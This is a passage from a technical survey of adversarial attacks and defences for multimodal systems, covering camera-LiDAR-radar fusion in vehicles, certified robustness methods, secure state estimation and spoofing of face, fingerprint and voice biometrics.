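The odd-one-out network has no output for "two channels altered". If an attacker forges a car's camera and LiDAR inputs so that they agree, and leaves the radar alone, the radar becomes the odd one out. A network that has learned to exclude whichever channel conflicts with the others may well exclude the radar, even though it is the only accurate channel.

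Yang and colleagues limit their claims to cases with three or more channels, one of which is false. They leave physical attacks and attacks on several channels to future work.

### Adversarial training with several inputs

Developers who expect attacks on several channels can train the whole network on them. Adversarial training for n channels means solving

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} J(\theta,\; x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n,\; y)\Big]$$

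where δᵢ is the attacker's change to channel i and is zero for channels they can't reach.

The attacker's inner search has to run repeatedly during training, and the attacker can choose among 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of n channels, which is three combinations for two channels, seven for three and 31 for five. With three channels, running a ten-step attack on every combination takes 70 gradient calculations per batch of training data, compared with one in ordinary training.

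A network trained only on attacks against all channels at once gets little training on cases where one channel is false and several are accurate, even though such attacks seem to include the weaker ones. Those cases are where the network most needs to learn which channels to rely on.

Wang and colleagues ran an early test of these choices on camera-LiDAR networks. Training an early-fusion network on attacks against the whole camera image lowered its ordinary score from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the network less robust to such attacks, except for very strong ones that defeated every network. Late fusion did become more robust to attacks on the whole image.

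Networks trained against false images also became considerably easier to fool through the LiDAR, and training against false LiDAR data usually made them somewhat easier to fool through images, though the effect was smaller. Training on both channels together avoided some of this but brought only modest gains, and it still left the networks more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks confined to the area around cars.

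Wang and colleagues think the networks overfitted to an unrealistically powerful attacker. After training on whole-image attacks, one network drew very large boxes around cars. Such boxes are hard to get wrong but not much use for driving. Training on attacks limited to the area around each car worked better. The team also trained against a quick one-step attack but tested against a stronger, multi-step one, which may explain part of the failure.

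Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, had more success by training against a single physical object. They designed it to sit on a vehicle's roof and simulated how it would appear to the camera and the LiDAR. Its shape affected both sensors, and its colours affected the camera. Unlike the cones of Cao and colleagues, the same object had to work on every vehicle in a dataset, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the scene in advance.

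They used two collections of street scenes, KITTI (about 12,000 vehicles) and XENITH (about 78,000). They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed a vehicle it had previously found or reported one that didn't exist.

| Detector | Object designed to fool | Success on KITTI | Success on XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 33% | 33% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Neither (random object) | 8% | 9% |
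| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 10% | 15% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera | 28% | 50% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both | 35% | 50% |

The camera made attacks on the LiDAR much less effective, but the camera itself was easier to attack. On XENITH, an attacker who could use both shape and colour did better against the two sensors than one who used shape against the LiDAR alone. An object designed on one dataset succeeded 17% to 18% of the time on the other.

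A full search for a new object at every training step would have taken too much computation, so Tu and colleagues kept one object throughout and improved it five times for each update to the detector. This reduced the attack's success on XENITH from 49.76% to 14.97%. Adding feature denoising, which smooths the features inside the camera part of the network, reduced it further to 10.82%. Average precision without an attack fell only from 84.64% to 83.97%. Compressing the images as JPEG files, which takes little computation and works against some digital attacks, gave almost no protection.

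The defence worked much better against hiding vehicles than against creating false ones. With denoising, the share of vehicles hidden fell from 43% to under 4%, but the share of attacks that produced false vehicles fell only from 12% to 8%. Many of the false vehicles appeared far from the real object. To combine the sensors, the detector assigns each LiDAR point a position in the image, and an error of a few pixels can attach features from a nearby object to points much further away. Some of these errors happen even without an attacker, because the camera captures its image in an instant while the LiDAR is still turning.

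Tu and colleagues don't make clear whether they designed a new object to attack the trained detector or tested the detector only on the kind of object used in training. They warn that the protection may not extend to other attacks. Still, their result fits Wang and colleagues' finding, since both studies had more success when the training attacks stayed within physical limits.

Newer work tries to direct the training towards the weakest input. In the method of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, the software first estimates how far an attack on each channel could raise the loss, using a first-order approximation. For a limit of ε on every number, this is roughly

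$$\epsilon \sum_j \left| \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j} \right|$$

added up over the numbers in that channel. Training then penalises the network for depending on channels where the estimate is high. One gradient calculation can supply the estimate for every channel, which is much cheaper than attacking each of them fully. Zhang and colleagues report robustness gains of 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% on three datasets, but in summarising these results they don't specify whether the attacker knew about the defence.

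Training can also align the representations of different modalities without making the system compare them when it decides. *RLBind* (2025) starts from LanguageBind, a model that places pictures, sound, thermal images and video in a shared numerical space. A strong gradient attack cut LanguageBind's accuracy on images from 74.07% to 2.84%. Adversarial training followed by cross-modal alignment raised accuracy under attack by up to 47.64%, which apparently means percentage points.

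If the researchers computed the attack on the retrained model, as is standard, they have already tested against an adaptive attacker, because there is no separate detector to avoid. But the results are for each modality separately, so an attacker who succeeds with an altered picture doesn't also have to forge a matching sound.

None of these training methods guarantees anything about attacks that nobody has tried. Certified methods can, though only for precisely limited attacks.

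### Two readings of the same image

Some defences described as multimodal use only one input channel. *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025) presents Multi-Shield, which compares the output of an ordinary image classifier with that of CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text.

If the classifier labels a picture "dog", CLIP compares the same picture with "Picture of a dog", "Picture of a parrot" and a similar phrase for every other possible label. Multi-Shield then calculates

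$$R(x) = \max_i h(x, P_i) - h(x, P_j)$$

where h is the similarity between picture x and phrase P, and j is the classifier's label. If the parrot phrase scores 0.31 and the dog phrase 0.22, R is 0.09 and the system declines to answer. It answers only when R is zero, which means that CLIP's best match is also the classifier's label. This is a strict "all" rule for two models.

Villani and colleagues count either a correct answer or a refusal as a success on an altered image. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, had a success rate of 0% under attack. Adding Multi-Shield raised the rate to 91.8% when the attacker targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attacker, who searched for an image that made both models agree on the same wrong label, reduced it to 20.4%, and the system refused to answer in only 0.4% of those cases.

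So the defence still helped, but most of its apparent strength depended on the attacker not knowing about it. An older detector in the same comparison fell from 96.1% to zero. For classifiers that had already been adversarially trained, adding Multi-Shield improved the result against an adaptive attacker by an average of only 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and about 5 on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

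False alarms in Multi-Shield also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7 to 8 points on ImageNet.

In this report's terms, Multi-Shield has one channel and two ways of processing it, so its two readings of an image don't count as orthogonal channels. The text doesn't add a second source of evidence, because the developer writes the phrases in advance and they contain no information about the particular image. Whoever controls the image therefore controls everything that differs from one decision to the next.

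Orthogonality is a matter of degree, however, and the two models have somewhat different weaknesses. Villani and colleagues could fool CLIP every time when they attacked it alone, and the ordinary classifier almost every time. Making the two errors match was harder. One altered image had to make both models choose the same wrong label, and in about a fifth of cases on CIFAR-10 their attack didn't find one.

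The results also suggest that similar designs share weaknesses. Villani and colleagues tested Multi-Shield on four other datasets, using two convolutional networks and a vision transformer as the ordinary classifiers. It protected the transformer least on all four. On STL-10, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, its success rates against an adaptive attacker were 61.2% and 51.5% for the convolutional networks and 17.2% for the transformer. The versions of CLIP that they name also use vision transformers, so a shared design is a plausible explanation, though they didn't test it.

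A more efficient attack might lower these figures further, since Bryniarski and colleagues have defeated other detectors that check the same image twice. A second reading may still be worth having for a service that receives only photographs, because it requires no new sensor. But a car with LiDAR can do better by comparing the picture with the LiDAR data, which the attacker can't change by altering pixels.

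### Sound and pictures

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, found that a defence worked better when it made the features of sound and pictures dissimilar rather than similar. One might expect similar features to work better because any conflict between the two channels would stand out.

One defence is for a network that recognises events, such as somebody playing a violin, from a video frame and its sound. The first part penalises similarity between the sound features and the picture features during training, which encourages the network to keep what is distinctive about each. The second part stores features from clean training videos in a memory bank. It then rebuilds each new video's features as a combination of a few stored ones, which should remove changes that don't resemble anything in clean data.

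The table shows accuracy on recordings of solo musicians, in percent.

| Training method | No attack | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.5 | 51.9 | 45.2 | 15.4 |
| Features pushed together | 89.4 | 52.9 | 45.2 | 31.7 |
| Features pushed apart | 91.3 | 70.2 | 46.2 | 36.5 |
| Pushed apart, with memory bank | 90.4 | 73.1 | 53.9 | 42.3 |

The full defence also helped on a larger and noisier set of videos, raising accuracy under attacks on both channels from 8.1% to 24.9%, though the network was still wrong about three times out of four.

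These figures cover only the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. When Tian and Xu used a repeated attack on both channels of the undefended network, its accuracy on the music recordings fell from 15.4% to zero. They do not report testing the defended network against this attack, or against one designed to get past the memory bank. The defence may therefore be much weaker than it appears from the table.

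Tian and Xu also found that a network can seem robust by ignoring one channel. A network that uses only the picture is immune to false sound, which raises its average score across the three attacks, but it can't benefit from accurate sound. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy on ordinary data as well as under attack.

These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, whose odd-one-out network worked best when the channels had a lot in common. Tian and Xu's network doesn't check for conflicts, so it can benefit from channels that contain different information. A consistency check works only on what both channels measure, so the ideal pair of channels for such a check would measure the same fact by different means.

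### Using earlier readings to decide which channel to trust

One disagreement often isn't enough to tell which source is false, but a history of disagreements may be. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) applies this idea to networks of vehicles and other agents that share sensor data. The system estimates how trustworthy each agent is, updates the estimate as data arrive, and gives trusted agents more weight when combining their data.

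Suppose a roadside unit has a 90% chance of being honest, and it reports a car that other agents with a clear view don't detect. If an honest unit would cause such a conflict 10% of the time and a compromised one 60% of the time (invented figures), Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.6} = 0.6$$

A second conflict of the same kind lowers the estimate to 20%, and a third lowers it to 4%. One innocent error does limited harm, but a false report that persists soon loses its influence.

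The system also has to estimate each agent's field of view, because an agent that can't see past a lorry doesn't contradict the others when it fails to report the car behind it. Hallyburton and Pajic tested their method against attacks on agents in the driving simulator CARLA. When they summarise these tests, they don't mention any attacker who adapts to the trust estimates, for instance by sending accurate data through an agent until it has a high trust score.

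Zhou and colleagues propose something similar for the camera and radar of a single car. Their framework would estimate the reliability of each sensor, compare the two, and then either reduce the weight of the suspect sensor or switch to the other. If the current readings aren't enough to tell which sensor is wrong, the system could also compare each sensor's readings with its own recent ones. Zhou and colleagues didn't build or test this defence. They say future tests should measure how reliably the defence picks the right sensor and how much delay it adds.

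Checks over time could also help when the channels agree on something false. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan, 2026) simulates this problem with matching false camera and LiDAR data, much like the phantom pedestrian of Khan and colleagues. An overlap check would pass the forgeries if they were well enough aligned, and an odd-one-out network might identify a third, accurate sensor as the faulty one. A comparison with earlier frames might still reveal that a pedestrian has appeared in the middle of an open road without walking there, unless the attacker has also forged the approach.

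## What can be proved when some channels are false

A proof that a defence works covers every attack within stated limits, so its value depends on whether real attackers stay within those limits.

### Ranges that enough sensors support

The simplest proof applies to sensors that all measure the same number, such as the distance to a car ahead. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) presents a method for sensors that report a range instead of a single value. A correct sensor's range contains the true value, while a faulty sensor may report anything.

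If at most f of n sensors are faulty, at least n − f of their ranges contain the true value, so it must lie where at least n − f ranges overlap. Marzullo's method finds all these overlaps and returns the smallest interval that contains them. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used proof-checking software to confirm that this interval always contains the true value.

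In this invented example, the car ahead is 20 metres away and an attacker controls the LiDAR. With f = 1, the method looks for distances that at least two of the three sensors support.

| Camera | False LiDAR | Radar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 | 14.8–15.2 | 19.5–20.5 | 19.5–20.5 |
| 17–23 | 17.5–17.9 | 19.5–20.5 | 17.5–20.5 |
| 14–26 | 14.8–15.2 | 19.5–20.5 | 14.8–20.5 |

In the first row, no other sensor supports the false distance, so it has no effect. In the second, the attacker chooses a distance within the camera's range, which makes the result less precise, but the result still includes the true distance. The attacker can't move the near end below 17 metres, because at least one of any two sensors that support a distance is correct. With a less precise camera, the attacker could make the result even less precise. In the third row, a cautious car might brake for an obstacle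 at 15 metres even though the method's guarantee still holds.

The result can also jump when a reading changes slightly. With the first camera, a false LiDAR range that ends at 16.99 metres has no effect, but one that ends at 17.01 metres moves the near end of the result from 19.5 to 17. Rushby generally prefers a variant by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the result. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) describes the variant as taking the (f + 1)th largest lower end and the (f + 1)th smallest upper end. Here it returns a less precise range, 17–20.5 metres, in both cases.

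If the attacker also controls the camera and makes both sensors report about 15 metres, the result excludes the true distance. Setting f to 2 restores the guarantee, but the method then accepts any distance that a single sensor supports, so the attacker can make the result as wide as they like.

### Why the limit is half of the sensors

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a similar limit for systems that change over time. They describe such a system by its state x, a list of numbers such as the distance and closing speed of the car ahead:

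$$x^{(t+1)} = A\,x^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = C\,x^{(t)} + e^{(t)}$$

A describes how the state changes from one time step to the next, C describes what each sensor measures, and y contains the readings. The attacker controls at most q of the p sensors, and the set of controlled sensors doesn't change over time. The attacker adds e, which is zero for honest sensors and can be anything for the others.

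Fawzi and colleagues show that software can always recover the state if and only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. The readings don't all have to differ at the same time step.

Suppose that only the camera and LiDAR measure the distance to the car, and that at most one of them is false. The camera reports 20 metres and the LiDAR 15. Either reading could be correct, and each possibility requires one false sensor, so no amount of computing can show which sensor is false.

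With p sensors, two states can differ on at most p of them, so the number of false sensors, q, must be less than p/2. Three or four sensors can tolerate only one false sensor, and five can tolerate two.

*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) relies on the same condition for vehicles. It compares the sensors in each group of p − q with the group's average. Every group contains at least one uncompromised sensor if p − 2q is at least 1. If a system lacks redundant sensors, the paper suggests adding them specifically for security.

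### Three different measurements are not a three-way vote

Besides a minimum number of sensors, the condition requires that the remaining sensors still determine the whole state after any 2q are removed. With three sensors and one possible attack, each sensor must be able to determine the whole state alone.

Suppose that a car's camera reads the number on a speed-limit sign, its LiDAR measures the distance to an obstacle, and its radar measures the obstacle's speed. If an attacker changes the number the camera reads, the other two sensors' readings can't be used to check it. The car has three sensors but only one source for each fact, so it can't correct a single false reading. Marzullo's approach also requires several sources for the same fact. *Masking Failures of Multidimensional Sensors* (Chew and Marzullo, 1990) describes combining several sensors that measure the same physical quantity.

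Sensors that measure different quantities can still be checked against each other if those quantities are linked over time. For example, a car that gets 10 metres closer every second is approaching at 10 metres per second, so repeated distance readings also give its speed. The table applies the condition of Fawzi and colleagues to two sets of sensors, assuming a constant speed and at least two readings.

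| What the sensors measure | Sensors that register a different distance | Sensors that register a different speed | False sensors tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR: distance; radar: speed only | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Camera, LiDAR and radar: distance | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The first set protects the speed but not the distance, because the radar's readings are the same whether the car started 15 or 20 metres away.

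Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all systems of this kind reach the maximum, the largest whole number below p/2. "Almost all" here refers to systems in which the numbers in A and C are chosen at random, so nearly every sensor carries some information about everything. Real sensors are more specialised (a LiDAR may carry no information about the number on a sign), so engineers have to check their own system. In the worst case, this takes 2ᵖ matrix calculations, which is only eight for three sensors.

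Finding the false sensors means looking for the smallest set of sensors that, if false, could explain the readings. This is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large system, but with three sensors there are few sets to try. Fawzi and colleagues also give a faster method, which minimises the total size of the discrepancies but may tolerate fewer false sensors.

Their proof assumes that the software has a correct model of how the system moves. The proof allows for known outside influences, but a car's software has no advance notice of when another driver will brake.

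### Starting from sensors known to be secure

The half-of-the-sensors limit applies when any of the sensors might be false. Engineers who know that certain sensors are secure can detect attacks on all the others at once, as Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, show for a simulated drone. (A zonotope is a geometric shape that can enclose a set of possible values.)

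The software uses the secure sensors to calculate which readings are possible without an attack, then calculates which are possible under each suspected attack. If these sets of readings overlap, an attacker may be able to stay hidden. The controller therefore makes small, limited changes to its commands to separate the sets. Once they no longer overlap, the software can provably detect the compromised sensors.

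Tian and colleagues tested this against false satellite-navigation and LiDAR data. Their method assumes that sensor noise stays within known bounds and that the engineers are right about which sensors are secure.

### MMCert's vote over random samples

These proofs treat each sensor as either correct or false. An attacker who alters a few pixels therefore makes the camera false, even though most of the image is accurate. A certified defence for a neural network instead proves that changing a particular input by less than a stated amount cannot alter the network's answer.

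Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, present what they call the first certified defence for multimodal models. Their attacker knows the whole model and can alter every modality at once, but only a limited number of elements in each, such as pixels or audio frames. It works like this:

1. The software randomly keeps a few elements from each modality and discards the rest.
2. A network trained on such reduced inputs gives an answer.
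3. The software repeats this many times with new random samples and chooses the most common answer.
4. From the votes, it calculates whether the attacker could have changed the result.

The last step depends on how often a sample contains no altered elements. If modality i has nᵢ elements, of which the software keeps kᵢ and the attacker alters rᵢ, the probability is

$$s = \prod_i \frac{\binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}}{\binom{n_i}{k_i}}$$

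The attacker can affect only the other samples, a share of 1 − s. In the worst case, all of these switch from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by 2(1 − s). Apart from small rounding terms, the answer is therefore safe if

$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-s)$$

where p_A is a lower bound on the leading answer's share of all possible samples and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's.

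Wang, Fu and colleagues tested MMCert on recordings of actors expressing one of seven emotions. From each 3.6-second clip, the software kept 5 of the 108 image frames and 1,000 of the 79,380 audio frames. They ran the network 100 times per clip and calculated the bounds with 99.9% confidence. When the attacker could alter eight image frames and eight audio frames, MMCert guaranteed the correct answer for more than 40% of the clips.

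In that test, s is about 0.61, so the gap must be at least 0.78. To establish this with 100 runs, at least 99 must agree. With ten altered frames in each modality, the gap must be 0.93, but even 100 unanimous runs establish only 0.83, which is why certified accuracy falls to zero at that point. More runs would help, though computing would increase in proportion. With these sample sizes, however, no number of runs could give a guarantee for 12 altered frames in each modality, because more than half of the samples would then contain an altered frame.

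The baseline, randomized ablation, guaranteed 0% of the clips when the attacker could alter eight frames in each modality. It is a certified defence designed for single-modality models, and Wang, Fu and colleagues extended it by sampling from a single list of image and audio frames. The guarantees of both methods almost certainly drop to zero at some point. By the formula, this happens after six or seven frames in each modality for the baseline and after eight for MMCert, so the gap between 40% and 0% comes from a difference of only one or two frames. The result also doesn't show that adding sound makes a system safer, because both methods used image and sound.

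Eight audio frames last about 0.4 milliseconds. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone who replaces a spoken word, let alone a whole voice.

Wang, Fu and colleagues also tested MMCert on colour and depth images of roads. They found it best to keep fewer elements from whichever channel the attacker can alter more, as long as ordinary accuracy doesn't suffer. A developer who knows one channel is more exposed can reduce its influence this way.

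### COMMIT's certificate for a turned or moved car

MMCert counts altered elements, but even a slight turn of a car changes many pixels and LiDAR points at once. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies camera-LiDAR detectors against this kind of change. The attacker can turn the car ahead by up to 30 degrees in either direction, or place it anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away. Both sensors' data change together, as they would on a real road.

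The certified detector adds random noise to many copies of the camera image and LiDAR points, then takes the median of the outputs. Huang and colleagues divide the range of angles into steps of 0.1 degrees and test the detector at each step. To cover the angles in between, they replace the median with a lower percentile:

$$\underline{q} = \Phi\big(-\sqrt{u^2 + v^2}\,\big)$$

Here u is the largest possible difference between the image and the one at the nearest tested angle, divided by the amount of noise added to the image. v is the same ratio for the LiDAR points, and Φ converts the result into a percentile of the normal distribution. For example, if the square root is 1, the 16th percentile replaces the median. The guaranteed confidence is the lowest one found this way across all the steps.

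The table shows the results for the full ranges, over 62 simulated scenes for each type of change. "Detected" is the share of scenes in which the detector is certain to report the car with a confidence above 0.8. "Located" is the share in which its box is certain to overlap the correct one by more than 0.5, measured as the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together.

| Detector | Sensors | Turned: detected | Turned: located | Moved: detected | Moved: located |
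|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that current fusion models are more robust than single-sensor models. The results for CLOCs support this for locating the car. For detecting the car, however, the camera-only detector has a better guarantee than CLOCs when the car is turned, and a better guarantee than FocalsConv when the car is moved.

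A provable accuracy of 0% doesn't always mean that an attack works. When the car could be anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away, the noisy version of SECOND still located it correctly in 81% of scenes at the worst distance the researchers found. The provable accuracy was 0% because they couldn't rule out a worse distance.

The noise can also make detection worse. When the car could turn by up to 20 degrees, the ordinary version of CLOCs detected it in every scene at the worst angle tested, while the noisy version detected it in only half. When the car could turn by up to 30 degrees, the noisy version still detected it in half the scenes, but the ordinary version did so in only 3%.

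Certifying the full range of angles takes 600,000 noisy samples, which Huang and colleagues consider acceptable because certification happens before anyone uses the detector. The certificates hold with 95% confidence and depend on an assumption about how images and points change within very small steps. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption on sample images but didn't prove it. All their data was simulated, and the images were only 64 by 87 pixels.

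### Objects that deceive every sensor

Cao and colleagues' altered cone and Zhu and colleagues' boards each affected several sensors at once, so they are useful for testing the assumptions behind the guarantees.

| Guarantee | What the attacker may do | Does it cover an object that deceives every sensor? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval fusion and secure state estimation | Make fewer than half of the sensors report anything | No |
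| Active exposure | Falsify any sensors except the secure ones | No, since the secure sensors would be false too |
| MMCert | Alter a few elements in each modality | Only if the object changes very few elements |
| COMMIT | Turn or move an ordinary car within a known range | Only if turning or moving the car is the whole attack |

For the first two methods, the number of false sensors matters, no matter how easily the attacker deceives them. A cone that fools a camera and a LiDAR produces two false sensors, but a car with three sensors can tolerate only one. To tolerate two, the car would need five sensors that measure the same quantity, and the cone must not deceive any of the other three. Adding two more cameras could easily make matters worse, because the cone might fool them too.

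MMCert's guarantee allows far too few altered pixels to cover a pattern on most objects. In the road test, the software kept 9,000 of the colour image's 465,750 pixels. The formula allows no guarantee once an attacker alters more than about 35 pixels of the full colour image, even if the depth image is accurate. The back of a car measuring 90 by 75 pixels covers 6,750 pixels, so a pattern on a ninth of it would cover 750.

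COMMIT comes closest to a guarantee against a physical joint attack, because it allows one change in the scene to alter both sensors' data. But it covers only changes that a few numbers can describe, such as an angle or a distance. Certifying every combination of angle and distance at the same resolution would take 600 × 500 = 300,000 steps and 300 million noisy samples. The shape of a dented cone depends on the positions of many points on its surface, and each point would multiply the number of steps again.

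## Checking a person by face, voice and movement

The proofs for sensors work because several sensors measure the same distance, but a caller's face and voice have no measurement in common. A bank can instead compare each with its records of the customer and check whether the two seem to come from one person speaking now. To pass all of these checks, an attacker has to imitate the customer's face and voice together.

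### How match scores become one decision

A biometric system recognises people by traits such as the face, voice or fingerprint. It compares each new sample with a stored one and computes a match score, which rises with their similarity. If the system checks several traits, a fusion rule combines their scores into one number.

The simplest rule adds or averages the scores. Under this rule, the caller in the earlier example would have passed with a forged face and a voice score of only 0.25, which a stranger's unforged voice might reach.

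The likelihood-ratio rule instead considers how common each score is among genuine customers and among impostors:

$$z = \frac{p(s_1 \mid \text{genuine})}{p(s_1 \mid \text{impostor})} \times \frac{p(s_2 \mid \text{genuine})}{p(s_2 \mid \text{impostor})}$$

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, and the formula assumes that they are independent within each group. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors. But developers usually estimate these probabilities from impostors who present their own faces and voices. Such impostors almost never get a high face score, so under the rule a high face score counts as near-proof of identity.

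Suppose a forged face gets a score that is 10,000 times as common among customers as among impostors, while the attacker's own voice gets a score that is 50 times as common among impostors as among customers. Combining the two ratios gives 10,000/50 = 200, so a system with a threshold of 100 lets the attacker in. The face score outweighs the poor voice match, just as it would for a real customer with a cold or a bad line.

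### Simulated forgeries

Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2009), in *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica*, measured how often a system that combined face and fingerprint accepted an attacker who had forged only the face. They simulated a perfect forgery by pairing a real photograph of the victim with somebody else's fingerprint. At a threshold that let in 0.1% of ordinary impostors, the likelihood-ratio rule accepted 42.99% of these attackers.

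As a remedy, the same research group proposed an extended rule that adds forgers to the impostor group. *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, 2009) also describes it. Ling and colleagues assumed that 1% of impostors attempt a forgery, and that a forged face succeeds 70% of the time and a forged fingerprint 30%. In the invented example, with voice in place of fingerprint, these settings lower the attacker's result from 200 to about 5. A customer with the same face score and a good voice match (a ratio of 100) still gets about 1,350. In the experiment, the extended rule accepted 4.33% of the attackers.

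This remedy's weakness is that somebody has to guess how hard each trait is to forge. Rodrigues and Govindaraju acknowledge in *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks* that such assessments had often been subjective ratings of low, medium or high.

Forging the other trait can also work. *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* (2010) reports that false acceptances rose dramatically when an attacker forged either the face or the fingerprint, and argues that extra traits also give an intruder more points to attack. Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, reviews simulations of a system that checked face, fingerprint and iris, in which forging one trait could still be enough to be accepted.

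### Tests with real fakes

All these simulations mainly assumed the worst case, in which forged traits get the same scores as real ones. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, tested this assumption with actual forgeries of faces and fingerprints. They confirmed that forging a single trait can be enough to fool the system, but found that the worst-case assumption can be too pessimistic.

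The table shows results from Akhtar, who worked in the same group. It gives the share of attackers accepted when the fakes were latex fingerprints and photographs displayed on a laptop screen. The researchers set each threshold to let in 1% of ordinary impostors.

| Fusion rule | Genuine users refused | Face forged | Fingerprint forged | Fingerprint, if the fake were perfect | Both forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
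| Sum | 17% | 16% | 28% | 69% | 46% |
| Product | 5% | 2% | 63% | 94% | 67% |
| Weighted sum | 5% | 2% | 65% | 95% | 68% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5% | 1% | 65% | 95% | 66% |

Under every rule except the plain sum, the fingerprint practically decided the result because its matcher was much more accurate than the face matcher. An attacker who had already forged the fingerprint raised the success rate by only one to three percentage points by forging the face as well. The plain sum gave the face more influence, which made a forged fingerprint less effective, but it refused about one in six genuine users.

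The success of an attack depended heavily on the quality of the fake. In a second set of tests, silicone fingerprints got past the likelihood-ratio rule 21% of the time, compared with the 97% predicted under the worst-case assumption. Personal photographs, like those an attacker might find online, did no better than an impostor's own face. But the worst-case assumption was quite accurate for photographs similar to the one on file.

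The extended rule barely helped, accepting 64.7% of the latex fingerprints compared with 64.9% for the ordinary likelihood ratio. Akhtar attributes this to the rule's pessimistic assumption about forgeries. He also kept the original settings, which treat fingerprints as the harder trait to forge, and this may also have contributed.

These percentages are a poor guide to how a bank's current system would perform. The matching software is old, and the researchers made up users by pairing one person's face with another's fingerprint. The fingerprint owners also helped make the fakes, which few victims of a real attack would do.

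Akhtar found that an attacker who forged both traits was still less likely to fool the combined system than to fool either single-trait system. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) found in simulations that combined systems were generally, but not always, more robust than single-trait ones.

### An "all" rule can also be lax

*Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) found that requiring every trait to pass did worst of the rules tested against forged fingerprints, although it seems the obvious way to stop one forgery from deciding the result. The researchers set each threshold so that the system refused 2% of genuine users, then measured how many attackers it accepted.

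| Fusion rule | No forgery | Fingerprint forged | Face forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| All must pass, same threshold for each | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Rule trained on simulated forgeries | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

A genuine user fails an "all" rule if either score is too low. Keeping refusals of genuine users down to 2% meant lowering the threshold until even their poor samples passed. At that threshold, an attacker's own face often passed too, so about half of the attackers needed to forge only the fingerprint.

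The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.6 percentage points for the 53.5% figure. The shared threshold was probably also a poor choice for two matchers of such different accuracy, and separate thresholds might have done better. Still, an "all" rule forces an attacker to forge every trait only if each check is strict enough to reject a stranger. If a bank loosens its voice check to avoid annoying customers, an attacker may be able to pass it without imitating the customer's voice.

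Biggio and colleagues also offer a way to test a rule without making fakes. They model a forged score as a mixture:

$$s_{\text{forged}} = \alpha\, s_{\text{genuine}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{impostor}}$$

When α is 1, the fake scores like the real person, and when it is 0, the fake is useless. The average α was 0.08 for the weakest group of fake fingerprints and 0.40 for the strongest. For faces, it was 0.38 for personal photographs and masks, 0.78 for printed photographs and 0.91 for photographs on a screen. A developer can raise α step by step to find the point at which one forged trait starts to determine the decision. Testing values close to 1 makes sense for a service that checks faces and voices over a video link, because generated faces and voices may improve after the system is in use.

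### Lips against sound

Score fusion treats the face and the voice as separate evidence. An attacker could therefore play a video of the customer with a cloned voice, and both might match. A synchrony check tests whether the movements of the face fit the timing of the voice.

A typical check cuts the call into short overlapping pieces. One network turns the images of the mouth into features v, and another turns the sound into features a. Developers train the two networks together so that features from the same moment of real speech are close to each other and features from different moments are far apart. The software then shifts the sound by different delays τ and computes the average distance:

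$$D(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert v_t - a_{t+\tau} \rVert$$

A genuine caller's sound might arrive two frames late, which is 80 milliseconds at 25 frames per second. D might then fall from 1.2 to 0.5 at that delay (invented figures). For a silent video with unrelated speech added, D would stay near 1.2 at every delay.

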